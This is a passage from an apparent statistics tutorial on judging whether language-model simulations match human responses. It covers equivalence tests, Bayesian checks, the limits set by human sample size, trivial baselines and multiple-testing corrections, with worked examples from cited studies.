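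The model, GPT-4o mini, labelled 100 items each from MovieLens, where people rate films from 1 to 5, and PolitiFact, where they judge how truthful politicians' statements are on a three-level scale. He et al. replaced one person at a time with the model and recalculated the agreement on repeated random samples of the items. They based the margin on the difference in agreement between two separate groups of people, multiplied by a fraction such as 0.5 or 0.8.

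| | MovieLens | PolitiFact |
|---|---|---|
| People in the group | 19 | 43 |
| Agreement, people only | 0.199 | 0.098 |
| Agreement with the model | 0.199 | 0.100 |
| Agreement with random labels | 0.164 | 0.090 |
| Average margin | 0.025 | 0.034 |
| Larger p-value, model | 0.004 | 0.155 |
| Larger p-value, random labels | 0.505 | 0.092 |
| Verdict for the model | equivalent | not shown |

He and colleagues conclude that the model can stand in for a person when rating films but not when checking facts. The MovieLens result is fairly convincing, because random labels clearly failed there. The PolitiFact result is harder to interpret. The model changed the agreement by only 0.002, far less than the margin, and still failed. Random labels also failed, but with a lower p-value than the model's. Replacing one of 43 people who barely agree with one another hardly changes the agreement, so this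 test can't distinguish a good substitute from a useless one.

The unstable margin probably contributed to the failure. Over ten repetitions, the PolitiFact margin averaged 0.034 with a standard deviation of 0.030, so it was probably close to zero in some repetitions, making the test impossible to pass.

Another problem with the p-values is that the t-test formula uses the number of random resamples, 300 in the main analysis, as the sample size. This is pseudoreplication again, because researchers can shrink the standard error by drawing more resamples without adding any items or people. For MovieLens, the p-values did tend to fall as the number of resamples rose. The spread of the resampled values already estimates the standard error, so dividing it by the square root of the number of resamples makes the result look too certain.

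In *ALTRA-TEST*, Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) note that He and colleagues offer several values for the fraction in the margin without recommending one. *ALTRA-TEST* sets its own margin as a percentage of the existing disagreement among people. The main version of the test is a non-inferiority test, which a model passes if it doesn't reduce agreement by more than the margin. Omar, Dror and colleagues argue that this suits annotation because a model that makes the labels more consistent is often an improvement, but an equivalence test would fail it.

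They also provide an equivalence variant for researchers who want to preserve the natural variety of human answers. It works like TOST but reads its limits directly from the resampled values. In simulations, they made the model exactly as error-prone as the people and counted how often it passed when the margin was 12.5% of the human disagreement:

| Items | Pass rate for an equally good annotator |
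|---|---|
| 100 | 7% |
| 200 | 36% |
| 300 | 52% |

The pass rate for clearly different annotators stayed below 5% throughout, but with 100 items, even a perfect match almost never passed this variant. The non-inferiority version is much easier to pass. With a margin of 10% and 100 items, models that were better than people passed 88% of the time.

Both studies test agreement statistics, not average choices. A model that rated every film slightly too high would hardly change the agreement among 19 people, even though its average was wrong. The argument for non-inferiority also doesn't apply to averages. Higher agreement may be better, but a model that gives away more than people do is no more accurate than one that gives away less. A claim that average choices match therefore needs both an upper and a lower limit on the difference.

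*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 conference paper, applied TOST to a different property of models, how well their confidence matches their accuracy. It set its margins in advance and compared three pairs of measurement conditions on 198 difficult science questions. All three equivalence tests were inconclusive. For one pair, which differed in temperature, the confidence interval excluded zero, so the data showed a difference but not whether it was small enough to ignore.

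### Bayesian alternatives

Some researchers prefer Bayesian methods, which can measure support for a match directly. *Improving Inferences about Null Effects with Bayes Factors and Equivalence Tests*, by Lakens, McLatchie and colleagues, presents Bayes factors alongside equivalence tests as ways to avoid reading a non-significant result as proof that an effect is absent. The two methods can disagree, usually because they test different hypotheses.

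The usual Bayes factor compares a true gap of exactly zero with a nonzero gap, so the researcher has to state which gaps to expect if the averages differ. If these expected gaps follow a bell curve centred on zero with an SD of 5 points, the observed gap of 3 points in the original example is about 1.2 times as probable under exact equality as under a difference. This is almost no evidence either way, which is consistent with the inconclusive TOST result.

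If the researcher instead assumes an SD of 20 points, the Bayes factor rises to 3.7 in favour of equality, and many researchers call anything above 3 moderate evidence. It rises because the alternative now gives more probability to gaps of 20 or 40 points, which the study clearly didn't find. A researcher who wants to report a match can therefore produce evidence for one by comparing equality with an implausibly extreme alternative.

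With more data, the two methods can disagree in the opposite direction. With a gap of 3 points and a standard error of 0.71, the Bayes factor under the narrower assumption is about 950 in favour of a difference, while TOST shows equivalence within 5 points. Both results are correct, because the true gap is almost certainly not zero and almost certainly less than 5 points. For most uses of a model, it is more useful to know that the gap is less than 5 points than that it is not zero.

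The *region of practical equivalence* is closer to TOST because it also uses a margin. The researcher starts with a *prior*, a distribution of how plausible each true gap seemed beforehand, and updates it with the data. If the prior treats all gaps as equally plausible, the original example gives an 81% probability that the true gap is within 5 points. Readers often want a probability like this, which TOST can't provide.

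A common Bayesian rule is to accept equivalence if the central 95% of the updated distribution lies inside the margin. This is somewhat stricter than TOST, which uses a 90% interval. With a gap of 1 point and the original standard error, the 90% interval runs from −2.7 to 4.7 and TOST shows equivalence. The 95% interval extends to 5.4, so the result is undecided under the Bayesian rule.

The prior can also make the rule much more lenient. Suppose the researcher believes beforehand that models are usually close to people and chooses a bell curve centred on zero with an SD of 2 points. Combined with the original data, this gives an interval from about −1.6 to 4.3, which is inside the margin, so the study that was undetermined under TOST now supports a match. But this prior gave a 99% probability to a gap of less than 5 points before any data were collected, so the researcher had largely assumed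 the conclusion.

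## How the human sample limits any claim of a match

A researcher who doesn't want the result to depend on a strong prior needs more data to narrow the interval. Model runs cost almost nothing, but if only 144 people are tested, running the model through the dictator game thousands of times soon stops helping. Extra runs shrink only the model's standard error, and most of the uncertainty about the gap between the two averages comes from the human sample.

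### The smallest margin a comparison can pass

TOST shows equivalence when the observed gap, plus 1.645 standard errors, is still smaller than the margin. (The 1.645 comes from the normal curve, and the t-distribution gives slightly more.) The standard error of the gap includes the human one, so it can't fall below 2 points in the example, however many runs the researcher adds. Even if the observed gap is exactly zero, the comparison can therefore pass only if

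margin > 1.645 × human SE

In the example, the limit is 1.645 × 2 = 3.29 points. With a margin of 5 and unlimited runs, the observed gap must be below 5 − 3.29 = 1.71 points to pass. The last column of the table gives the probability of passing for a model whose true average equals the human one.

| People | Runs | SE of the gap | Smallest margin that can pass | Largest gap that passes at a margin of 5 | Perfect match passes |
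|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 144 | 100 | 2.24 | 3.68 | 1.32 | 45% |
| 144 | 1,000 | 2.02 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 59% |
| 144 | unlimited | 2.00 | 3.29 | 1.71 | 61% |
| 576 | 100 | 1.41 | 2.33 | 2.67 | 94% |

Even with infinitely many runs, a perfect model would fail the test about four times in ten. Recruiting 432 more people would reduce that failure rate far more than adding any number of runs.

Researchers can calculate the minimum human sample before collecting data. With the margin expressed in human SDs, a single average needs more than (1.645 / margin)² people, which is about 271 for a margin of 0.10 SD and 68 for 0.20 SD. At these sizes, a model would pass only if the observed gap were practically zero. For a perfect model to pass 80% of the time, the study needs about 860 people for the narrower margin and 214 for the wider one. All these figures assume unlimited model runs.

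Comparing a difference between two conditions takes more people than comparing a single average, because both human averages contain sampling error. In *What Does Matching a Human Intervention Effect Establish?*, Shao, Rezaei and Kamali call the limit the *precision floor* and put the minimum at about 540 people per condition for a margin of 0.10 SD and 136 for 0.20 SD.

They also give an example in which the floor is very high. In a human experiment, groups of five pooled what they knew to reach a decision, with or without a language model as facilitator. The facilitator raised the number of facts that came up by 2.9, with a standard error of 0.81. Each condition had 70 groups, and each group counts as one observation because its members talk to one another. The precision floor is 1.645 × 0.81 = 1.33 facts, almost half the effect. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 played the group members, the facilitator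 added only 1.02 facts. The 95% interval for the shortfall extended 1.67 facts to each side, and would still have extended 1.59 with unlimited simulated groups.

The floor applies only to independent samples. Suppose instead that the model played once as each of the 144 people, from a description of that person, and that its gifts had an SD of 10 and a correlation of 0.5 with theirs. The differences within pairs would have an SD of about 20.9, so the standard error of the gap would be 1.74 and the smallest margin 2.86 points. If the correlation were below about 0.2, one paired answer per person would give a larger standard error than unlimited independent runs.

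### Model answers as cheap estimators

Haobo Yang, in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data*, is more optimistic about extra runs. One of the paper's theorems is that a test's power grows with the number of responses, and since model responses are nearly free, researchers can make power as high as they like. In Yang's example, a study of 100 people has about a 52% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 SD, compared with over 99.9% for 1,000 model responses.

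The formula behind these figures assumes that the model's responses contain the same true effect as people's. If an appeal for generosity raises the model's gifts by 0.2 SD but has no effect on people, the formula still gives a 99.9% chance of a significant result. Extra runs make the estimate of the model's behavior more precise, whether or not people behave the same way.

Other theorems in the paper are meant to close this gap by showing that the model's averages approach human ones. They rest on ten assumptions, of which these matter most here:

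- The training data are a representative sample of the target population's responses.
- The training data include the conditions that the researcher wants to study.
- Responses are bounded, and there are finitely many conditions.
- The model settles on the best approximation to human responses that its type of model allows, and the error left over from training vanishes.

Even then, the averages converge with more training data, not more runs. If the best available approximation is biased, the bias remains. Yang calls representative training data the most stringent requirement and the one most likely to fail in practice. Yang also excludes safety-critical uses and manipulations unlike anything in the training data.

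Yang's protocol also requires human data. It uses at least 500 paired human and model answers to estimate the bias, and stops if the bias is as large as the effect of interest. Otherwise, the next step is the equivalence test, typically with a margin of 0.01 on a 0–1 scale.

That margin requires a very large human sample. Yang's first worked example has a variance of 0.04, or an SD of 0.2, so the margin is a twentieth of an SD. Testing a single average would take at least 1,083 people, and testing a difference between two conditions would take about 2,165 in each. If about 75% of people answer yes to a yes/no question, the variance is nearly 0.19, and testing a single average would take about 5,100 people. In the dictator game, the equivalent margin of 1 point would require about 1,560 people instead of 144.

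The paper's three worked examples use wider margins and report that TOST passes in all of them. With independent samples, none of them could pass:

| Example | People per condition | Margin | Smallest margin that can pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes, 0–1 scale | 100 | 0.02 | 0.047 |
| Purchase intent, 7-point scale | 85 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| Teaching methods, in SDs | 175 | 0.1 | 0.176 |

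The first example reports a p-value below 0.01. Under the paper's formula for the standard error, which treats the samples as independent, the p-value for those sample sizes would be at least about 0.3, even if the two effects were identical. The examples are illustrations, so the mistake doesn't affect the theorems, but a validation that copied their designs could not succeed.

Validating a model can also cost more than the human study it was supposed to replace. In another example, Yang compares a study of 2,000 people, which costs $16,000 at $8 each, with a design that uses 500 people and 3,246 model responses and costs about $4,006. Validating the model within 0.01, at the same variance of 0.04, would take at least 4,330 people and cost $34,640. The model could still save money if researchers then used it for many questions without new human data, but they would have to assume that the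 match holds for those questions.

### How many people a model is worth

Huang, Wu and Wang (2025), in *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?*, ask when a researcher should stop generating simulated answers. In their illustration, 40% of people answer yes, while the model does so 60% of the time. With up to six simulated answers, the confidence interval is too wide to be useful. With about 18 or more, it is so narrow that it excludes the true human rate, and further answers only make the wrong estimate look more certain.

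The remedy requires human answers to similar questions. For each question, it calculates an interval from the first *k* model answers and checks whether the interval contains the observed human average. It then selects the largest *k* for which misses stay rare and uses that many model answers for the new question. For yes/no questions, this *k* can be read as the number of human respondents the model can stand in for.

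By a rough calculation, if a model's true averages typically miss the human ones by 5 points in games like the invented one, its answers are only about as informative as those of (24 / 5)² ≈ 23 randomly chosen people. A thousand runs of the model would give a standard error of about 0.3 points, but its answers would still be only as informative as those of about 23 people.

### A prediction of no effect

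A large human sample lets a model pass with a reasonable margin, but a pass may still mean very little. Shao and colleagues study this problem for treatment effects, which are the differences an intervention makes, rather than for average levels. Suppose another 144 people play the dictator game after reading an appeal for generosity and give 4 points more on average than the first group, with the same SD. The standard error of this effect is √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.83 points. To test a model, the researcher runs it with and without the appeal and uses TOST to compare the appeal's effect on the model with its effect on people.

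Now consider a rule that predicts an effect of zero for every treatment, which Shao and colleagues call the *zero reference*. It needs no model and has no sampling error. It passes TOST when

|human effect| + 1.645 × human SE < margin

In the example, the left side is 4 + 4.65 = 8.65 points. With a margin of 10, the zero reference passes, so a model that ignored the appeal would also pass if the researcher ran it often enough. Anyone with the human results can calculate this before running the model.

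A simulation *separates* from the zero reference if it passes while the zero reference fails. In the example, this is possible only for margins between 4.65 and 8.65 points. Below that range no prediction can pass, and above it a prediction of zero passes too. The range is always as wide as the observed human effect, so when the effect is small, only a narrow range of margins allows a meaningful pass. Recruiting more people moves the range towards narrower margins but doesn't widen it.

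Separation can also happen by chance, especially when the zero reference only just fails. In one example from Shao and colleagues, a model that doesn't respond to the treatment at all would show separation 43% of the time with a margin of 0.20 SD. With margins up to 0.185 SD, separation would work as a test of response with an alpha of 0.05. Shao and colleagues therefore recommend calculating the probability of chance separation in advance.

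They applied the check to an archive of GPT-4's predictions for 70 survey experiments in the United States. The original researchers had predicted 156 differences between conditions. With a margin of 0.20 SD, the results were:

| | GPT-4 passes | GPT-4 fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero reference passes | 42 | 30 | 72 |
| Zero reference fails | 16 | 68 | 84 |
| Total | 58 | 98 | 156 |

GPT-4 passed 58 times, less often than a rule that always predicts zero. A simulation that responds to no treatment, but is as noisy as GPT-4's predictions, would pass 61.4 times on average. GPT-4's passes are therefore no evidence that it can predict treatment effects.

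The 16 separations are good evidence that it can, since the same unresponsive simulation would produce only 1.58 on average. GPT-4's predictions also correlated at 0.81 with the observed effects. Their errors were mainly in the size of the effects. Their mean squared error was only 10% lower than that of the zero reference, but rescaling the predictions by a factor estimated from the other studies made it 66% lower. The number of passes then rose to 76, and the zero reference also passed in 54 of those cases.

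Shao and colleagues chose the margin for this archive afterwards and label the analysis exploratory. But at a narrower margin of 0.10 SD, no independent simulation could have passed in 63% of cases, because the human results were too imprecise.

### The audit of Claude Sonnet 5.5

In a preregistered test, Shao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 simulate two experiments on climate opinion. One told some of its 4,003 American participants that 79% of Americans think people in the US should try to fight global warming. The other gave 3,361 people in 11 countries, all of whom believed in climate change, the corresponding figure for their own country. Both measured whether the message changed what people intended to do, such as talking about climate change. The model answered as each participant, with and without the message, in separate sessions.

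The registered margin was 0.10 SD. The four comparisons covered the average effect in each experiment and how strongly the effect depended on a person's earlier misjudgment of public opinion. Sonnet passed three of them.

The zero reference passed all four comparisons. The messages had barely changed people's intentions, by 0.007 SD in the first experiment and 0.031 SD in the second, and the human samples were large enough to rule out effects of 0.10 SD. Two smaller models, Qwen and Gemma, predicted that the first message would slightly reduce people's intentions, and they still passed that comparison. The researchers could have predicted all of this from published results when they registered the margin, but they added the zero-reference check only after seeing the data.

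The test also checked separately whether the models responded to the message at all. People who had underestimated public support the most should raise their estimates the most, and a model that ignores the message can't reproduce this pattern. Sonnet showed the pattern, with a slope of −0.162 in the first experiment compared with −0.182 for people. But its beliefs about public opinion rose by only 0.065 SD on average, about a fifth of the 0.351 SD rise among people. The 90% interval for this difference lay entirely outside the margin, so here the data establish a mismatch. The researchers chose to highlight this result after seeing the data, but it is much more informative than the three passes.

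### Trivial baselines for averages

The precision floor applies directly to averages, but a prediction of zero usually doesn't make sense for them. An effect of zero means that a treatment did nothing, whereas an average gift of zero is a very specific claim about behaviour. Researchers who compare averages need another baseline that requires no insight into people, such as the midpoint of the scale. It passes when

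|baseline − human average| + 1.645 × human SE < margin

In the dictator game the midpoint is 50 points, and the left side is 20 + 3.29 = 23.29. The midpoint fails at any sensible margin, so a model that passed would be closer to the human average than the midpoint is. GPT-4o gave exactly half in every run of the dictator game in the study by Wang and colleagues, so it would do no better than the midpoint. But suppose people average 49 points in another scenario, with the same standard error. The left side is then 4.29, so the midpoint passes with a margin of 5, and a model could pass by always choosing the middle of the scale.

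A midpoint can also be too easy to beat. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Averages*, compared ten models with people in an unpublished 2010 experiment on buying instant noodles under 12 different promotions. They measured how far each prediction was from the human share, averaged over the promotions:

| Prediction | Error for buying at all | Error for choice of brand |
|---|---|---|
| Best model | 0.023 | 0.055 |
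| Overall human share, whatever the promotion | 0.013 | 0.180 |
| Equal shares for every answer | 0.452 | 0.211 |

Almost everyone bought noodles, so every model easily beat the baseline of predicting 50%, but none beat the baseline of predicting the overall human share. Four models predicted a purchase every time, which gave an error of only 0.048. For the choice of brand, several models clearly beat both baselines, so those models captured something about how promotions change people's choices.

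The overall human share is a hard baseline to beat because it uses human answers from the conditions being tested. Leaving out the condition being predicted would make the baseline fairer, and closer to the situation of a researcher who has human data for some scenarios and wants to predict a new one. That researcher could also use the average from the most similar scenario as a baseline.

More elaborate baselines can also match or beat models. *LLMs as survey respondents* (2026) used similarities in question wording to predict answers to two surveys on automated vehicles. The three models it tested generally did better, but on one survey this method matched them when only about 20% of the human answers were known. In *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), no model beat a lookup by demographic group on the General Social Survey, and on the World Values Survey the models were 14 to 22 percentage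 points less accurate than the lookup. These last results concern individual answers, and a model can predict those poorly and still get the average right.

The calculations for separation also work for averages, with the distance between the baseline and the human average replacing the treatment effect, but the results need a more modest interpretation. Separating the model from the midpoint shows only that the model does better than the midpoint, and another simple rule might do just as well as the model.

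### Agreement about significance

Many researchers check whether a significance test gives the same result for the model as for people, without setting a margin. In *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychological experiments. It reproduced 76% of the main effects, meaning that its results were significant and in the same direction as the originals. In the version published in 2025, which covered 156 experiments and three models, the rates were between 73% and 81%, according to Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua pioneers a paradigm in AI-driven social sciences study*.

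These rates are much less impressive given how often the models produced a significant effect when people showed none. GPT-4 did so in 71.6% of those cases, and the three models in the later version did so in 68% to 83%. Because the models often produced significant results whether or not the human result was significant, the significance of a model's effect provides very little information about the human result, though its direction provides some.

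Li, one of the researchers, suggests as an explanation in Tsinghua University's account that a model's answers vary less within each condition, which makes differences easier to detect. In the appeal for generosity, for example, an effect of 4 points isn't significant with 144 people per condition (t = 1.41, p = 0.16). If the model shows exactly the same effect, with its SD of 10 and 100 runs per condition, the result is significant (t = 2.83, p = 0.005).

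The opposite also happens. If the appeal raised people's gifts by 6 points and the model's by 12, both effects would be significant and the study would count as a successful replication, even though the model's effect was twice as large. As with averages, the number of runs can change whether the model's effect is significant.

Agreement on significance also needs a baseline. In the archive of 70 experiments, the zero reference, which never predicts a significant effect, agreed with the human result in 93 of 156 cases because most of the human results weren't significant. GPT-4 agreed in 91 or 110 cases, depending on how Shao and colleagues calculated its standard errors. In Cui and colleagues' collection, most effects were significant, so a rule that always predicted significance would have agreed often.

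*HumanStudy-Bench* (2026) found that one simulation best reproduced the results of significance tests on the human data, while another best reproduced the effect sizes. One version of GPT-5 Nano had the second-best score for effect sizes but one of the worst for significance results.

Cui and colleagues also compared effect sizes. Only 19% of GPT-4's confidence intervals contained the original effect, but this figure is hard to interpret. Like the one-sample t-test, it treats the human estimate as exact, so a narrow interval can miss that estimate even if the model matches the true human effect. More convincingly, most of GPT-4's effects were above the upper end of the human confidence interval, which allows for noise in the human sample. GPT-4 clearly exaggerated many effects that count as successful replications.

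Studies of averages have a similar problem when researchers test people and the model separately against the same fixed value. In the dictator game, both people and the model give significantly less than half. A model that gave only 5 points on average would produce the same result, so the test doesn't show that the model's average matches the human one.

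## Testing many scenarios and many models at once

Studies usually test more than one model or game. Suppose a researcher tests 10 models in 20 scenarios like the dictator game and compares each model with people in each scenario. That makes 200 *scenario-model pairs*, each with its own t-test. Even if every model's true average matched the human average in every scenario, the researcher should expect 200 × 0.05 = 10 significant differences at an alpha of 0.05. The researcher could offer a plausible explanation for each of these differences even though all of them were due to chance.

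The *family-wise error rate* is the probability of at least one false rejection in a set of tests. For k independent tests of true null hypotheses, each at the 5% level, it is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 40% for 10 tests, 64% for 20 and almost 100% for 200.

### Three corrections on one list

Suppose six models play the dictator game and the researcher compares each with the same 144 people. Every model has 100 runs and an SD of 10, so the standard error of each gap is 2.24 points, as before. Model F is the one from the original example, and all six are fictitious. The last three columns give each correction's threshold for each p-value.

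| Model | Gap | p-value | Bonferroni | Holm | Benjamini-Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.5 | 0.001 | 0.0083, reject | 0.0083, reject | 0.0083, reject |
| B | 5.9 | 0.009 | 0.0083 | 0.0100, reject | 0.0167, reject |
| C | 5.0 | 0.026 | 0.0083 | 0.0125, stop | 0.0250, reject |
| D | 4.9 | 0.030 | 0.0083 | – | 0.0333, reject |
| E | 4.5 | 0.045 | 0.0083 | – | 0.0417 |
| F | 3.0 | 0.18 | 0.0083 | – | 0.0500 |

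Without any correction, five of the six differences are significant.

The *Bonferroni correction* divides alpha by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 6 = 0.0083, and only model A passes that threshold. It works because the probability of at least one false rejection is never larger than the sum of the separate probabilities for each test, and six tests at 0.0083 each add up to 0.05. Frane, defending such corrections, points out that Bonferroni also limits the expected number of false rejections, which is stricter than limiting the family-wise error rate.

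*A Simple Sequentially Rejective Multiple Test Procedure* (Holm, 1979) gives a method for rejecting more null hypotheses without raising the family-wise error rate. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 0.05 / 6. If it is below that threshold, the researcher compares the next with 0.05 / 5, then the next with 0.05 / 4, and so on until one fails. Models A and B pass, but model C's p-value of 0.026 is above its threshold of 0.0125, so the procedure stops and rejects nothing more.

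To see why the looser thresholds are safe, suppose four of the six models truly match people. The probability that at least one of those four has a p-value below 0.05 / 4 is at most 5%. If none does, Holm's procedure can't reject any of them. When it reaches the first of the four, it has rejected at most the two models that really differ, so its threshold is at most 0.05 / 4.

In one of Holm's examples with ten tests, Bonferroni detects both of two medium-sized effects 43.9% of the time, and Holm's procedure detects both 56.5% of the time. Aickin and Gensler (1996), in *Adjusting for multiple testing when reporting research results*, call Holm's procedure "uniformly better" and recommend reporting adjusted p-values, which readers can compare directly with 0.05. With six models, a researcher multiplies the smallest p-value by 6, the next by 5 and so on, and raises any result that is lower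 than the one before it to match it. For models A to F this gives 0.006, 0.045, 0.104, 0.104, 0.104 and 0.18. The procedure multiplies the largest p-value by one, so that value often stays the same. Holm notes as a limitation that his procedure doesn't produce narrower confidence intervals than Bonferroni.

Benjamini and Hochberg (1995), in *Controlling the False Discovery Rate*, proposed limiting a different error rate, the *false discovery rate*. This is the expected share of rejections that are false, counted as zero if nothing is rejected. Their procedure starts with the largest p-value and compares each one with a threshold of 0.05 times its rank, counting from the smallest, divided by the number of tests. F's p-value of 0.18 is above its threshold of 0.05, and E's p-value of 0.045 is above 5/6 × 0.05 = 0.0417. D's p-value of 0.030 is below its threshold of 0.0333, so the procedure rejects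 D and everything with a smaller p-value, including C, even though C's p-value is slightly above its own threshold.

Six tests at a threshold of 0.0333 would produce 0.2 false rejections on average if every null hypothesis were true. The procedure rejects four of the six, and 0.2 / 4 is 5%. It picks the most lenient threshold that keeps this ratio of expected false rejections to actual rejections at 5% or below.

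When every null hypothesis is true, the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate, because any rejection is then false. Otherwise the false discovery rate is usually lower, so controlling it allows more rejections. Benjamini and Hochberg illustrate this with a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. Three of the 15 comparisons are significant under the Bonferroni correction, and their procedure adds a fourth, the reduction in deaths (p = 0.0095).

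### Which tests belong together

Every correction needs a list of tests, called a *family*, and statistics can't settle what goes on the list. It depends on the claim. For the 200 pairs, some possible claims are:

| Claim | Tests in the family | Bonferroni threshold |
|---|---|---|
| This model differs from people in at least one scenario | 20 | 0.0025 |
| At least one model differs from people in the dictator game | 10 | 0.005 |
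| At least one model differs from people somewhere | 200 | 0.00025 |
| All ten models differ from people in the dictator game | 10 | 0.05, no correction |

The claim in the last row needs no correction for multiple testing because it requires all ten tests to reject. If even one model truly matches people, the claim is false, but that model's test wrongly rejects at most 5% of the time, so the chance of making the claim falsely is also at most 5%.

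Arunasalam, Pickering and colleagues (2025) make a claim of this kind in *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks*. They gave six models and 100 Americans 30 everyday tasks, such as adding a tip to a restaurant bill or choosing between a cheap flight and a greener one, and found that all six models differed significantly from people in 21 of the tasks. That claim would need no correction for multiple testing within a task, only across the 30 tasks.

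They used Holm's procedure anyway, on comparisons between all seven groups. That makes 21 pairs per task, only six of which include people. If all 21 form one family, the first threshold for a task is 0.0024, compared with 0.0083 for just the six that include people. A researcher interested only in how models compare with people would do better to leave out the other 15.

Benjamini and Hochberg argue that the family-wise error rate matters when one false rejection would probably make the overall conclusion wrong. This applies to a paper that announces a single striking divergence among 200 scenarios. The false discovery rate is more suitable when the aim is to list scenarios worth retesting with new participants. About three false rejections among 60 would waste some money but wouldn't ruin the project.

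This freedom is easy to abuse. Splitting the 200 tests into 20 families of ten raises the Bonferroni threshold from 0.00025 to 0.005 and the limit on the expected number of false rejections from 0.05 to 1. The higher threshold is fair if the 20 scenarios answer separate questions, but not if the paper then highlights the most dramatic result from all of them. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can also be abused. Suppose the researcher added 14 models that always keep everything. Their p-values would be tiny, so model E would rank 19th of 20 and its threshold would rise to 0.0475. Its gap of 4.5 points would become significant because of unrelated models. The researcher should therefore fix the families in the same registered plan as the prompts and the number of runs.

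### Objections to correcting at all

Some statisticians and scientists think researchers should not correct for multiple tests. *Dealing with multiple testing* (2020) traces the clearest version of this objection to Rothman's *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990). Rothman argues that corrections reduce false rejections of the null hypothesis only by causing researchers to miss more real effects. He also argues that corrections rest on a "universal null hypothesis" that chance is the first explanation to consider for anything we observe, whereas empirical research assumes that nature follows regular laws.

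Frane replies that this misdescribes the corrections. Bonferroni and similar methods limit the family-wise error rate even if only some of the null hypotheses are true, so a researcher can use them without believing that every result is due to chance. They also test each hypothesis separately. Another critic had compared them to a doctor who orders 20 laboratory tests and learns only that some are abnormal, but Frane says this describes a single test of all the hypotheses together.

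Rothman's point about missed effects is harder to answer. With 200 tests, a true gap of 8 points would reach Bonferroni's threshold less than half the time, whereas a single test would detect it 95% of the time. A researcher who wants to know where models go wrong may reasonably decide that Bonferroni misses too many real gaps and control the false discovery rate instead.

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, object to the null hypothesis itself. They rarely believe that an effect is exactly zero, so they see little point in guarding against the rejection of a true null hypothesis. They worry more about getting the direction or size of an effect wrong. In their example, a programme for premature infants ran at eight sites. Its effect was significant at seven sites without correction, at six with false discovery rate control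 and at five with Bonferroni correction. They would rather fit a multilevel model, which pulls the eight estimates towards one another.

Gelman and colleagues' premise that no null hypothesis is exactly true fits comparisons between models and people well, but it doesn't make uncorrected tests safe. Suppose the true gap is 0.5 points in all 200 pairs. About 11 tests will reject at 0.05. A rejection requires an observed gap of at least 4.4 points, roughly nine times the true one, and about a quarter of the rejections will point in the wrong direction. They care about these errors in size and direction. A stricter threshold makes the errors rarer, but the few gaps that still pass exaggerate the true gap even more.

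Another complaint is that whether one model's gap counts as significant depends on how many other models the researcher tested. Model B's gap of 5.9 points is significant when tested alone, not significant under Bonferroni with five other models, and far from significant among 200 pairs. This seems less strange if the correction is a rule for deciding which results to announce, since the gap and its ordinary confidence interval stay the same however many other tests there are.

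### When correction makes a match easier

Corrections for multiple testing guard against false claims of difference. But like any stricter alpha, they make it easier to claim a match if a researcher treats a non-significant result as evidence of one. The table shows what happens to the invented study as the number of tests in a Bonferroni family grows.

| Tests | Threshold | Largest gap that passes | True gap of 5 passes | True gap of 8 passes |
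|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 4.4 points | 40% | 5% |
| 10 | 0.005 | 6.3 points | 72% | 23% |
| 20 | 0.0025 | 6.8 points | 79% | 30% |
| 200 | 0.00025 | 8.3 points | 93% | 56% |

The people, the model and their answers are the same in every row. With 200 tests, a model that truly gave 38 points on average when people gave 30 would be counted as matching them more than half the time.

Arunasalam and colleagues also count, for each model, the tasks on which it did not differ significantly from people after Holm's correction. The count was 4 out of 30 for GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, and 0 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They use these counts to argue that models rarely agree with people. The argument is sound, because the counts could not have been higher without the correction. But the counts would be a poor way to rank the models. If a paper used them to argue that a model resembles people, each added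 test would favor that conclusion, because Holm's correction gets stricter as the number of tests grows.

In other cases the correction makes no difference, and the misreading is still tempting. In a pilot study by Vitali and Banaji, models and people rated a person who said that a man who poured concrete was more likely to be a construction worker than a woman who did the same. On a scale from 1 to 7, where lower means harsher, people's ratings averaged 3.82 and GPT-4o's averaged 3.58. The p-value was 0.09 both before and after Holm's correction, because it was the largest of the six p-values from comparisons between a model and people.

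Vitali and Banaji report that GPT-4o "did not significantly differ from humans" and describe its average as close to the human one. Their published averages and SDs give a 95% interval for the gap of about −0.51 to 0.03. GPT-4o could be half a point harsher than people, since the data fit a gap of that size about as well as they fit no gap.

### Ten models, one human sample

Researchers almost always compare all their models with the same people, since a separate human sample for each model would be very expensive. The tests are therefore not independent. In each scenario, every gap is a model's average minus the same human average, so if the 144 people happened to be unusually stingy, every model looks more generous than it should.

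The squared standard error of each gap is 5, of which 4 comes from the people and is shared by all the models, so the gaps of any two models have a correlation of 4 / 5 = 0.8. More model runs raise the correlation because they shrink the part that isn't shared. With unlimited runs the correlation approaches 1, and ten models that truly match people would pass or fail together.

The expected number of false rejections doesn't change, but they come in clusters. Suppose all ten models truly match people in a scenario:

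| | Separate human samples | One shared human sample |
|---|---|---|
| Expected false rejections | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one | 40% | 17% |
| Average number when there is at least one | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| Chance that half the models or more "differ" | 1 in 16,000 | about 4% |

The false rejections in a cluster are also nearly always in the same direction. If seven of ten models from different companies all seem significantly more generous than people, the reason may be one unrepresentative sample of people rather than something general about language models. In the list of six models above, every gap is positive. If the true human average were 34 instead of 30, a difference of only two standard errors, the gaps would shrink to between −1 and 3.5 points.

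When the same people also answer all 20 scenarios, the errors are correlated across scenarios. If people's answers in two scenarios have a correlation of 0.5, two gaps from those scenarios have a correlation of 0.4. Separate papers can share an error too. Vitali and Banaji took their human answers from an earlier study, as did the kidney and economic-game studies described earlier. If ten teams compare new models with the same published human sample and all find the same divergence, they have confirmed something about the models without checking the human average.

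Bonferroni's and Holm's corrections remain valid because they don't require independent tests, but they are stricter than necessary. For ten models compared with one human sample, Bonferroni's family-wise error rate is about 2.3% instead of the allowed 5%, which reduces the tests' power.

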